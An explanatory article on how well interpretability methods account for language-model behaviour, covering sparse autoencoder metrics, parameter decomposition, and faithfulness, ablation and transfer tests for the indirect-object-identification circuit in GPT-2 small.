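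*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inserted one SAE into each of nine open models. The increase in loss ranged from 0.08 nats in Google's Gemma-2-9B to 0.24 nats in Pythia-6.9B, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell by 8% to 21%. Some of the increase came from the single direction along which the activations vary most. Handling that direction separately reduced the increase by 44% in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, but by no more than 11% in the other eight models.

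### Loss recovered

Many papers convert the increase in loss into a percentage called loss recovered. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Aligned Training* (2026) both use the common version:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the unmodified model, L_SAE is the loss with the SAE inserted, and L_zero is the loss after replacing the whole activation with zeros. A score of 1 means the model's loss hasn't changed. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than zeroing the activation, and a negative score means it is worse.

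Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, the model with the SAE has a loss of 3, and the model with the activation deleted has a loss of 13. The score is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2) = 10/11, or 91%. But the typical probability of the correct token has fallen from 14% to 5%, a large drop for a language model.

The score is high because the baseline is so bad. Deleting the activation at a middle layer removes nearly everything the model has computed about the text. Giving every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary the same probability results in a loss of 10.8, lower than the 13 in the example, so this uniform guess would score 20%.

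The nine-model comparison includes several Pythia models tested on the same text, so their losses can help calibrate the scale. Pythia-6.9B had a loss of 2.97. Pythia-1.4B, about a fifth of its size, had a loss of 3.19, and Pythia-70M, about a hundredth of its size, had a loss of 4.54. If the loss from deletion were again 13, replacing Pythia-6.9B with Pythia-70M would "recover" 84% of the loss, and replacing it with Pythia-1.4B would recover 98%.

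The score depends on the baseline. Some researchers replace the activation with its average instead of zeros, which usually raises the loss less. If using the average gave a loss of 6 in the example, the same SAE would score 75% instead of 91%. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that scores with different baselines are not comparable.

The measure also separates SAEs poorly near the top of its range. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million randomly chosen tokens recovered 99.5% of the loss, and one trained on 500 million tokens recovered 99.7%. Both used more than 1,700 active features per token to rebuild activations with 2,304 entries, which required little compression.

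A score can exceed 100%. *Prisma* (2025) reports that inserting SAEs into some layers of the image models CLIP and DINO lowered the loss. An altered model that does better at the task is not behaving like the original, so some researchers also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the altered model's probabilities are from the original's. It is zero only if the two are identical.

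### Converting lost performance into training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed measuring an SAE by the compute needed to train a language model that performs as well as the original does with the SAE inserted. Their GPT-4 SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to the zero baseline, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted was only about as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

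Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a version that doesn't require training new models. They find the point in training when the original model had the same loss as the altered model. If that point came 30% of the way through training, they report that the altered model recovers 30% of pretraining compute.

Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a small increase over the final loss is equivalent to a large cut in training compute. The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied finished training with a loss of 2.71. An increase to 2.84 is equivalent to losing 73% of its training compute, and an increase to 3.02 to losing 92%. These percentages apply only to that model. Converting an increase of 0.1 nats into lost compute for the models in the nine-model comparison would require their own training curves.

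The main practical objection to the measure is that many developers don't publish training curves, and fitting a scaling law (a formula that predicts loss from compute) precisely enough is difficult. Bushnaq and colleagues knew of only one other method for which anyone had reported the figure, the GPT-4 SAE from 2024. They also note that comparing models this way assumes that developers used compute about equally efficiently to train them. Reading the percentage off a single training run tends to give a higher figure than using a scaling law, because a model partway through training is usually worse than one whose training was planned to end at that point.

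The 98.2% and 10% figures don't measure how much of GPT-4's behavior the SAE explains. Much of any text is easy to predict, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute will still agree with the full model on many tokens. GPT-4 with the SAE inserted could also have the same loss as that smaller model but fail on different inputs. The compute measure does show that the SAE lost much of what the last 90% of training added, which is not apparent from the 98.2% score. Those gains probably include many of the abilities people use large models for.

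An SAE can be useful without reproducing the model well. Someone monitoring a model for one dangerous topic needs a reliable feature for that topic and may not care about the rest of the dictionary. This usefulness has to be tested separately, and the results so far are mixed. Shi and colleagues describe comparisons in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods, such as prompting and probes, at detecting concepts and steering models. In another set of tests, classifiers built on SAE features did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression on the activations, although they did better on some datasets.

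### Variance explained and the clustering baseline

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE) alongside the loss. SAEs often reach an FVE of 90% or more. Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared SAEs with a much cruder method to test whether such high scores are strong evidence that activations are sums of a few features.

K-means clustering sorts activations into a fixed number of groups and replaces each activation with the average of its group, without breaking it into parts. Heimersheim applied it to Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 entries, using either 4,096 or 16,384 groups. Clustering explained 86% to 87% of the variance at one layer and 72% to 75% at the next.

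If clustering explains 80% of the variance and an SAE explains 90%, the SAE has reduced the unexplained variance by only half. It also uses many features per token, while clustering uses only one group. To make the comparison fairer, Heimersheim first captured the 100 main directions of variation and then clustered what remained. This explained 94% to 95% of the variance at the first of the two layers and 86% to 88% at the other, roughly as much as basic SAEs do.

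Heimersheim considers the result evidence neither for nor against SAEs. Better SAEs still outperformed plain clustering, and those available for such a small model may have been weak. But the result removes one argument for SAEs, since a method that assumes nothing about how features combine can also reach a high FVE.

Even the definition of FVE varies. The usual formula divides the average squared error by the average squared distance from the mean, then subtracts the result from 1. Heimersheim found that SAEBench, a common set of SAE tests, instead divided each activation's squared error by its own squared distance from the mean and averaged the ratios, which gives more weight to activations close to the mean. Suppose one activation has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5, and another has a squared distance of 99 and a squared error of 9.9. The usual FVE is 1 − 10.4/100,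 or about 90%. Averaging the ratios 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.3, for an FVE of 70%.

FVE also depends on the range of text an SAE is trained on. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs on text from a single domain, and their FVE was about 15% to 20% higher than that of Gemma Scope, a public collection of general-purpose SAEs for the same models. The specialized SAEs fit better because they cover a narrower range of text, so the higher figure applies to a smaller part of what the model does.

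### What the features leave out

Making the dictionary larger reduces the error, but apparently not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that *The Geometric Wall* (2026) writes as

unexplained share of variance = A(k) × n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

where n is again the number of features in the dictionary and k is the number active on each token. A, α and B are quantities that depend on k. As n grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and only B(k) remains. With the constants Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, B is about 20% of the variance when 32 features are active and 18% when 128 are. For a layer of Gemma 2 9B, a similar fit by other researchers gave 18.6%.

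These floors are extrapolations beyond the largest dictionaries anyone had trained, and Shi and colleagues caution that the floors don't prove that some variance is beyond the reach of every method. One possible cause is unstructured noise in the activations. Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries barely helped on purely random data. Some of the model's information may also be spread over too many directions to fit a short list of features.

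Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the remainder is predictable, so it is not only noise. They took about 247,000 activations from each of several models and fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error. On held-out activations, the R-squared was between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the SAE. Predicting only the size of the error was more accurate, with an R-squared between 0.70 and 0.95. In an ordinary regression, errors this predictable from the inputs would indicate that the regression had the wrong form.

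Engels and colleagues summarize the first result by saying that about half of the error is linearly predictable. Shi and colleagues point out that the R-squared behind this summary is an average over the entries of the activation, not a share of the total error. For example, suppose the errors in two entries have variances of 9 and 1, and the linear map predicts the second error perfectly and the first not at all. The average R-squared is 0.5, but the map accounts for only 10% of the total variance in the errors.

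The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed about constant in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely. When they trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were harder to interpret. This suggests the unpredictable part contains fewer features that a larger dictionary would learn. It still affects the model's performance, because both parts raised the loss in proportion to their size.

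Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. An average FVE can therefore combine text on which the features work well with text on which they consistently work badly. Someone using features to check a model's behavior would want to distinguish the two, which they can't do from the average alone.

Earlier work by Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors raise the loss more than equally large random changes to the activations, which suggested that SAEs were missing something especially important. Later researchers compared the errors with changes that point from one real activation toward another and found no such difference. Changes that resemble real activations probably affect the model more than arbitrary ones, so SAE errors may be no worse than other realistic changes.

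### Replacing several layers

Most of these tests replace the activations at one layer. Explaining a whole computation in terms of features requires replacing them at many layers, and errors at one layer then affect the next. Each SAE was trained on activations from an unmodified model, so replacing an earlier layer gives the next SAE unfamiliar inputs, which it reconstructs less accurately.

One remedy uses the fact that each layer carries forward much of the activation from earlier layers. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) predicted each chosen layer of Pythia-1.4B from the previous chosen one with a linear map, trained the SAE only on the part that the map did not predict, and then replaced the activations at four layers. The new SAEs explained less of the variance in the original activations than ordinary SAEs did (78% to 86%, compared with 82% to 90%), but they preserved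 the model's predictions better when each SAE received clean activations. With 320 active features per layer, the loss was 2.40 nats, compared with 2.26 for the original model.

In actual use, each SAE receives activations that earlier replacements have already altered. When tested this way, ordinary SAEs did better when very few features could be active, while the new ones did better with 160 or 320. Poduval and colleagues also found that, for ordinary SAEs, replacing all four layers together did much less damage than the sum of the damage from replacing each one alone, perhaps because information lost at one layer cannot be lost again at the next. Tests of single layers therefore don't reliably predict the effect of replacing several.

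These SAEs preserved more of the behavior while explaining less of the variance. Shi and colleagues describe the same mismatch in an earlier experiment, where an ordinary SAE used 593 features for the direction with the highest variance, even though changing that direction had almost no effect on the output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two features for it. Training only to reconstruct activations can therefore waste much of the dictionary on things the model doesn't use.

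### Splitting the weights

Even a perfect SAE would describe only the information present at a layer, not how the model computes it. Bushnaq and colleagues, a team from the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere, split the model's weights instead. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, starts by writing each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

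Each piece measures how far the incoming activation points along one direction, v, and outputs a corresponding amount of another direction, u. The last term, Δ, is what the pieces don't reproduce, and training keeps it small.

A second network then estimates how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down, so that as few pieces as possible count as important, but it also requires the output to stay nearly the same when the unimportant pieces are ablated. A piece with an importance of 0 can be turned down by any amount, while one with an importance of 1 stays at full strength. A further penalty discourages pieces that are important on many tokens, because such a piece may combine several unrelated functions.

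Every combination of these ablations has to preserve the output, because removing all the unimportant pieces together can hide a mistake. Suppose one piece raises the probability of "yes" and another lowers it by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, so both appear unimportant, but removing just one changes the answer. There are too many combinations to test, so training uses some chosen at random and others chosen by an optimizer to change the output as much as possible. The method is named after these adversarial ablations.

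Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model they had trained. They decomposed every weight matrix except those that convert tokens to activations and back, for a total of 24. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces ended up in use, and on average 205 of them had an importance above zero at any one token.

| Pieces kept, without Δ | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
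|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82% shows that the pieces add up to nearly the original weights, but using all of them at every token doesn't identify which ones are important. The 12% is more relevant to a reader of the explanation, because it measures how well the model does with only the 205 or so pieces that the method selects for each token. The 27% is higher partly because much of the supposedly unimportant computation remains.

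Bushnaq and colleagues compare their range of 8% to 27% favorably with the 10% for GPT-4, because they replaced nearly the whole model, whereas the SAE replaced a single layer. But GPT-4 is much larger, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. So the comparison doesn't show that parameter decomposition would do as well on a model of that size.

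Bushnaq and colleagues made a better comparison by also training transcoders on the same small model. Transcoders imitate the output of an MLP layer using a few active features, and the researchers replaced all four MLP layers with them at once. Under each method's standard training, parameter decomposition reduced the model's performance less for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objectives, although the transcoders did worse than parameter decomposition when tested on an objective they hadn't been trained for.

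The adversarial test showed a clear limit. An optimizer set how much the unimportant pieces were scaled down, and the researchers measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original model's after different numbers of optimization steps.

| Optimization steps | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 optimization steps, the model still wrote text that made some sense. After 160, its predictions had almost nothing in common with the original model's, although the optimizer had only changed pieces that were supposed to matter little or not at all. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks wouldn't necessarily be desirable, and it is unclear how much resistance a good explanation needs. Researchers rarely test SAEs this severely, so the breakdown doesn't show that parameter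 decomposition is less faithful than SAEs. Shi and colleagues note that no outside group has yet audited the method, and that nobody has reported results for models with more than about 100 million parameters.

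## How much of a task does a circuit account for?

A circuit only has to account for a single task, whereas a sparse autoencoder stands in for an entire layer and has to handle whatever text the model reads. Circuits should therefore be the mechanistic explanations most likely to come close to full coverage.

The best-studied case is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a language model with about 120 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out which parts of the model produce that answer. They wrote 15 sentence templates for the prompts and filled them with random names, places and objects.

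### The heads in the circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers, each with 12 units called heads, and the circuit uses 26 of these 144 heads. Together, the 26 heads carry out a simple algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

| Group of heads | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
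| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", detect the repetition and pass on where the first one was |
| Induction | 4 | Pass on the same information by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do the name movers' job if those are ablated |
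| Negative name mover | 2 | Push down the name they attend to, mostly "Mary" |

Wang and colleagues found these groups by working backward from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to particular later parts of the network while leaving its other routes alone. They also tested what the duplicate token and induction heads send. Swapping in these heads' output from prompts with a different position signal had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Swapping in their output from prompts with a different name but the same position signal had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore mostly send a pointer to the first "John", not the name itself.

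Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, expecting the model's preference for the correct name to disappear, but it fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, called backup heads, had taken over the copying.

The circuit leaves out the MLPs, although the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. Wang and colleagues let every MLP run as usual in all of their tests, so the scores below measure how well 26 attention heads account for the work of all 144.

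### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities. A token whose logit is d higher than another's is eᵈ times as likely. Across many prompts, GPT-2 small gives the correct name a logit that is on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, which makes it about 35 times as likely.

Let F(M) be this average logit difference for the full model M, and F(C) the average when only the heads in circuit C work normally. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its mean over similar prompts that contain three different names. Those means still carry information that all the prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next, but not which name appeared twice. They then defined three criteria, in which K is any set of heads from the circuit, v is a single head, and ∖ means "without":

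- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K.
- Minimality: for every v there should be some K for which removing v as well makes a large difference, so that |F(C∖(K and v)) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of that difference. The correct name is about 35 times as likely as the other name under the full model, and about 22 times as likely under the circuit.

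Completeness matters because networks contain backup mechanisms. Suppose a model has two mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful but leaves out the other. Removing the included mechanism from both the circuit and the model reveals the omission, because the circuit then fails while the model still works.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible subsets K, too many to test them all. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small differences, which suggested the circuit was complete. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst case by adding one head to K at a time, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The subsets they found mixed heads from several groups and had no clear common feature. The circuit did better on minimality, because every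 head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some K.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, at least as small as the full circuit's. But it failed the completeness tests with random sets and whole groups, which the full circuit had passed, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favored the less complete explanation.

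Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect (0.4%). This is good evidence that the model does detect repeated names, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit.

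### What to put in place of the missing parts

Later work usually reports a normalized faithfulness score:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the measure of performance, usually a logit difference, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", in which every component is ablated. The formula has the same structure as loss recovered, with the empty circuit at 0 and the full model at 1. The 87% above is the simpler ratio F(C)/F(M), which uses a logit difference of zero as the baseline. If the empty circuit had a logit difference of 1, the normalized score for the same circuit would be 82%.

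Both scores depend on what replaces the ablated parts. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses an average, and resample ablation uses the value from another prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that any replacement can harm the model in two ways. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect researchers want to measure, and it can insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. For example, a value from a prompt about Gary and Nora may conflict with what the remaining heads have computed about Mary and John.

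Optimal ablation is designed to reduce spoofing. It replaces a component's output with the single constant that keeps the altered model's predictions closest to the original's. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage, even one drawn at random, because the average damage from a set of constants can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. By this reasoning, most of the damage that researchers had attributed to missing information came from spoofing.

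The effect on whole circuits is large too. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) computed normalized faithfulness on the IOI task for the 26-head circuit and for circuits found by three automated methods. ACDC removes connections (edges) one at a time when doing so hardly changes the output. EAP-IG estimates the effect of each edge from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which edges to switch off.

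| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The circuit and model are the same across each row, but the results depend on the replacement. The hand-built circuit accounts for 96% of the logit difference with one replacement and 64% with another, and it scores higher than the ACDC circuit under optimal ablation but not under resampling. A score above 1 means that the circuit's logit difference in favor of the correct name is larger than the model's, which can happen when the circuit omits heads that reduce that difference.

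The score also depends on other details of the ablation procedure. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that no two of seven earlier circuit studies had used the same procedure. In their tests on the IOI circuit, ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, while ablating heads at every token position, instead of only at positions outside the circuit, lowered it. Ablating edges at specific positions, which best matched the original hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%.

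Even the order of averaging changed the result. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 77%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first (67% and 200%) and then averaging gives 133%. Wang and colleagues had used the first method. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts under a fixed procedure, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average partly because its overshoots on some prompts offset its shortfalls on others.

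Li and Janson think there is one best way to remove a component when measuring its importance, but Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of removal method, or ablation, helps define the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose program they knew exactly, because a compiler had written its weights. One of its edges carried only token positions, which are the same for every input. That edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which puts the same information back. Three automated methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined "correct" with the same kind of ablation the methods used.

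Optimal ablation doesn't remove this ambiguity. A constant fitted to IOI prompts can supply information that all those prompts share, including that the next token should be a name. Optimal ablation is therefore a good way to study how the model picks between two names, but not why it outputs a name at all.

### Causal scrubbing

An ablation score measures whether the parts in a circuit are enough to produce the behavior, not whether the descriptions of those parts are correct. Swapping the labels "duplicate token" and "name mover" in the table of heads would not change the score.

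Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests the description too. If an explanation claims that a head passes on only the position of the repeated name, swapping the head's output between any two prompts with the same position should not change the behavior. Researchers make all the swaps the explanation permits, throughout the network at once, and measure how much of the behavior remains. A wrong or incomplete description permits swaps that damage the behavior. Wang and colleagues' test of position and name applied similar reasoning to one claim about a few heads.

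The swaps have to be done separately for every path from input to output, because one head may serve different purposes on different paths. Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full test impractical. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through any of 12 heads at each layer or skip the layer, which gives 13¹² (about 23 trillion) paths through the attention heads alone. Most later studies have ablated heads or edges instead.

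### A common benchmark

If every study uses its own ablations, nobody can tell whether newer methods find better circuits. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixes the prompts, replacement values and scoring formula for four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about an object's color, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, which is about 65 times as large.

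They also noticed that researchers had used faithfulness for two purposes. Some wanted the components that help the model do a task, while others wanted every component that affects the outcome, including those that hurt. The benchmark therefore has two scores. Both use f(Cₖ), the normalized faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

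The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's performance departs from the model's in either direction, so 0 is best. CMD is therefore closer to measuring how much of the model's behavior a circuit explains.

Random circuits had a CMD of about 0.7. On IOI, the best method for each of the four models scored between 0.01 and 0.03, and on arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B the best score rounded to zero. The same model's best score was worse, at 0.18, on the harder science questions, which were the task closest to ordinary use.

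A method can have a low CMD even if its small circuits don't explain the task. The integral gives every percentage point of circuit size equal weight, so 90% of the weight falls on circuits with more than a tenth of the edges. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing until they contain 5% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 10% on. Its CMD would still be about 0.07, which looks excellent.

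Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a known circuit for IOI, so they could check whether the methods found it. They measured how often a method ranks a true edge above a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.81, while the version of EAP-IG that did best overall on CMD and CPR scored 0.71. A method can therefore do well at matching the model's performance but less well at finding the parts the model uses.

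A second track of the benchmark tests whether particular features represent a concept, such as the position of the right answer. SAE features did no better on this track than the raw entries of the activation. For this track, Mueller and colleagues discarded all prompts the model answered incorrectly. This common practice in interpretability research leaves open whether the explanations also cover a model's mistakes.

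### Do circuits reproduce a model's mistakes?

Zhang and colleagues used 100,000 new IOI prompts to test whether each circuit chose the same name as GPT-2 small. The model preferred the wrong one of the two names on 884 prompts. They compared the circuits' choices with the model's separately for the prompts it got right and those it got wrong.

| Circuit, under mean ablation | Normalized faithfulness | Matches the model's correct answers | Matches the model's errors |
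|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two names to choose from, random guessing would match half of the model's errors. The circuits matched fewer than half because they usually gave the right answer where the model gave the wrong one, and they are more accurate at the task overall than the model they are supposed to explain.

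The three-step algorithm that the circuit implements serves as a simple baseline. It always gives the correct name, so it agrees with GPT-2 small on the 99.1% of prompts that the model gets right and reproduces none of its errors. The hand-built circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of prompts. It matches some of the errors, but it also departs from the model on 0.5% of the correct answers, which outnumber the errors by more than a hundred to one. The circuit therefore predicts which name the model will choose no better than the algorithm does. It still explains how the model carries out the algorithm, which is what Wang and colleagues set out to find.

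Changing the ablation method didn't solve the problem of matching the model's errors. Resampling raised the hand-built circuit's match with the errors to 40.6% but cut its match with correct answers to 91.2%, so some of the gain probably came from the circuit making more mistakes in general. Optimal ablation lowered the match with errors to 10.0%. It minimizes the average departure from the model, and errors make up less than 1% of the prompts, so they carry little weight in that average.

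The results on other tasks were more varied. In one, a small model completes the documentation of a Python function by choosing among 14 argument names, and it is wrong 35% of the time. A hand-built circuit of eight heads had a faithfulness of 1.017 under mean ablation but matched 77.1% of the model's correct answers and only 35.8% of its errors. The EAP-IG circuit for the same task matched 65.6% of the correct answers and 69.4% of the errors, so a circuit can match both about equally well, though this one matched neither especially well.

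Zhang and colleagues considered whether the gap arises because errors are rare in the data used to build circuits. On the harder science questions, Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38.4% of those examples, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its errors. The CMD for this model and task was 0.05, which does not reflect the difference. When they gave errors half of the total weight in the search for the ACDC circuit on IOI, the match with errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, and the match with correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

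Another possible reason is that errors tend to be close calls. If the model's top two answers have nearly equal logits, a slight inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice, whether or not the model was right. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared each error with a correct answer that the model had preferred by about the same margin. This shrank several of the gaps on the science questions. For Llama-3.1 8B on the harder set, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 54.9% of errors and 80.0% of all correct answers, but only 46.7% of those with similar margins, so close calls explained the gap in that case.

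For IOI, the circuits matched correct answers more often than errors even among prompts with similar margins, so close calls don't explain the result. Among these prompts, the hand-built circuit under mean ablation matched 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. The gap also remained for the other three circuits and under all three kinds of ablation, although for EAP-IG with resampling it fell from 46 percentage points to 22. Some gaps also remained on the science questions, including 15 to 21 points for Gemma on the easier set.

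### Restoring the missing heads

Since the full model makes these errors, something the IOI circuit leaves out must cause them. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions, each one head at one position, for a small set that would reproduce errors without spoiling the correct answers. They settled on 63, which more than triples the circuit's original size.

On 26,000 held-out prompts with 225 errors, the additions raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its match with correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random additions of a similar structure, the circuit reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Shifting its preference toward the repeated name, by an amount that lost as many correct answers, let it reproduce 20%. The improvement therefore depended on which heads were added, not just on a larger circuit or a general bias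 toward the wrong name.

The improvement is modest in absolute numbers. The larger circuit matched 137 more errors but lost 106 correct answers, so it disagreed with the model on 332 prompts instead of 363. The rule that always picks the correct name disagrees on 225. On a fresh set of 5,200 prompts, correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues had meant to allow.

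The added heads do explain some of the model's mistakes. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, Courtney gives a bone to someone, and the model answers "Courtney". The added heads bring in information about the object, here the bone, which changes how the S-inhibition heads handle the repeated name. Feeding the altered inhibition signal into the original circuit was enough to produce the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 newly matched errors. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the object information with that for "snack", the correct name returned on 107 of them. Holding the inhibition heads fixed during the replacement undid 68 of those corrections.

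Five heads in the first layer that process the correct name were a second influence. They change how easily the name movers can find that name later, and this effect alone accounted for 35 of the 137 errors.

The original algorithm ignores the object, because what John hands over is irrelevant to who receives it. In GPT-2 small, the object does matter slightly, enough to decide the answer on a few prompts in a thousand. Averaging the logit difference over many prompts hides this kind of effect.

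### Transfer to other versions of the task

Even a circuit that matched every error would have been shown to do so only on the prompts used to test it. The evidence for the IOI circuit, which people describe as the way GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, comes from 15 templates with two names. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task works on others. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing one thing at a time, such as the number of names or the word order. For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit limited to 5% of the model's edges, then ran it on the other variants.

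These are normalized faithfulness scores for three versions of the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small. The third version replaces the names with labels such as "Person X".

| Circuit from prompts with | Two names | Three names | Letter labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | **0.73** | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Three names | 0.68 | **0.56** | 0.61 |
| Letter labels | 0.60 | 0.67 | **0.83** |

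To decide whether the circuit Cᵢ from variant i transfers to variant j, Rai and colleagues compared it with the circuit Cⱼ built for that variant, using the same test prompts Dⱼ:

shortfall = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

A transfer counted as a failure if the shortfall was larger than the variation expected from the choice of test prompts. For example, the circuit for two names had a shortfall of 0.83 − 0.56 = 0.27 on letter labels, where the expected variation was 0.04.

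| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding (which object is in which box) | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants, across three models | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. Some transferred in one direction but failed badly in the other. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the last box's own circuit scored 0.93. The last-box circuit showed no shortfall on questions about the first box. This may be because it contains the mechanism for the first box, along with something more.

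The failures don't all mean that the model uses a different mechanism. GPT-2 small gets only 61% of the three-name prompts right, so a low score there may only mean that it can barely do the task. The search also doesn't find the best circuit of a given size, since in the first table the circuit for letter labels does better on three names than the circuit built for three names. Two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's data shared only 58% of their combined edges, so the median overlap of 45% between variants that transferred neither way is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it appears. The change from names to letters is stronger evidence, because circuits for those two variants failed to transfer in both directions in all three models.

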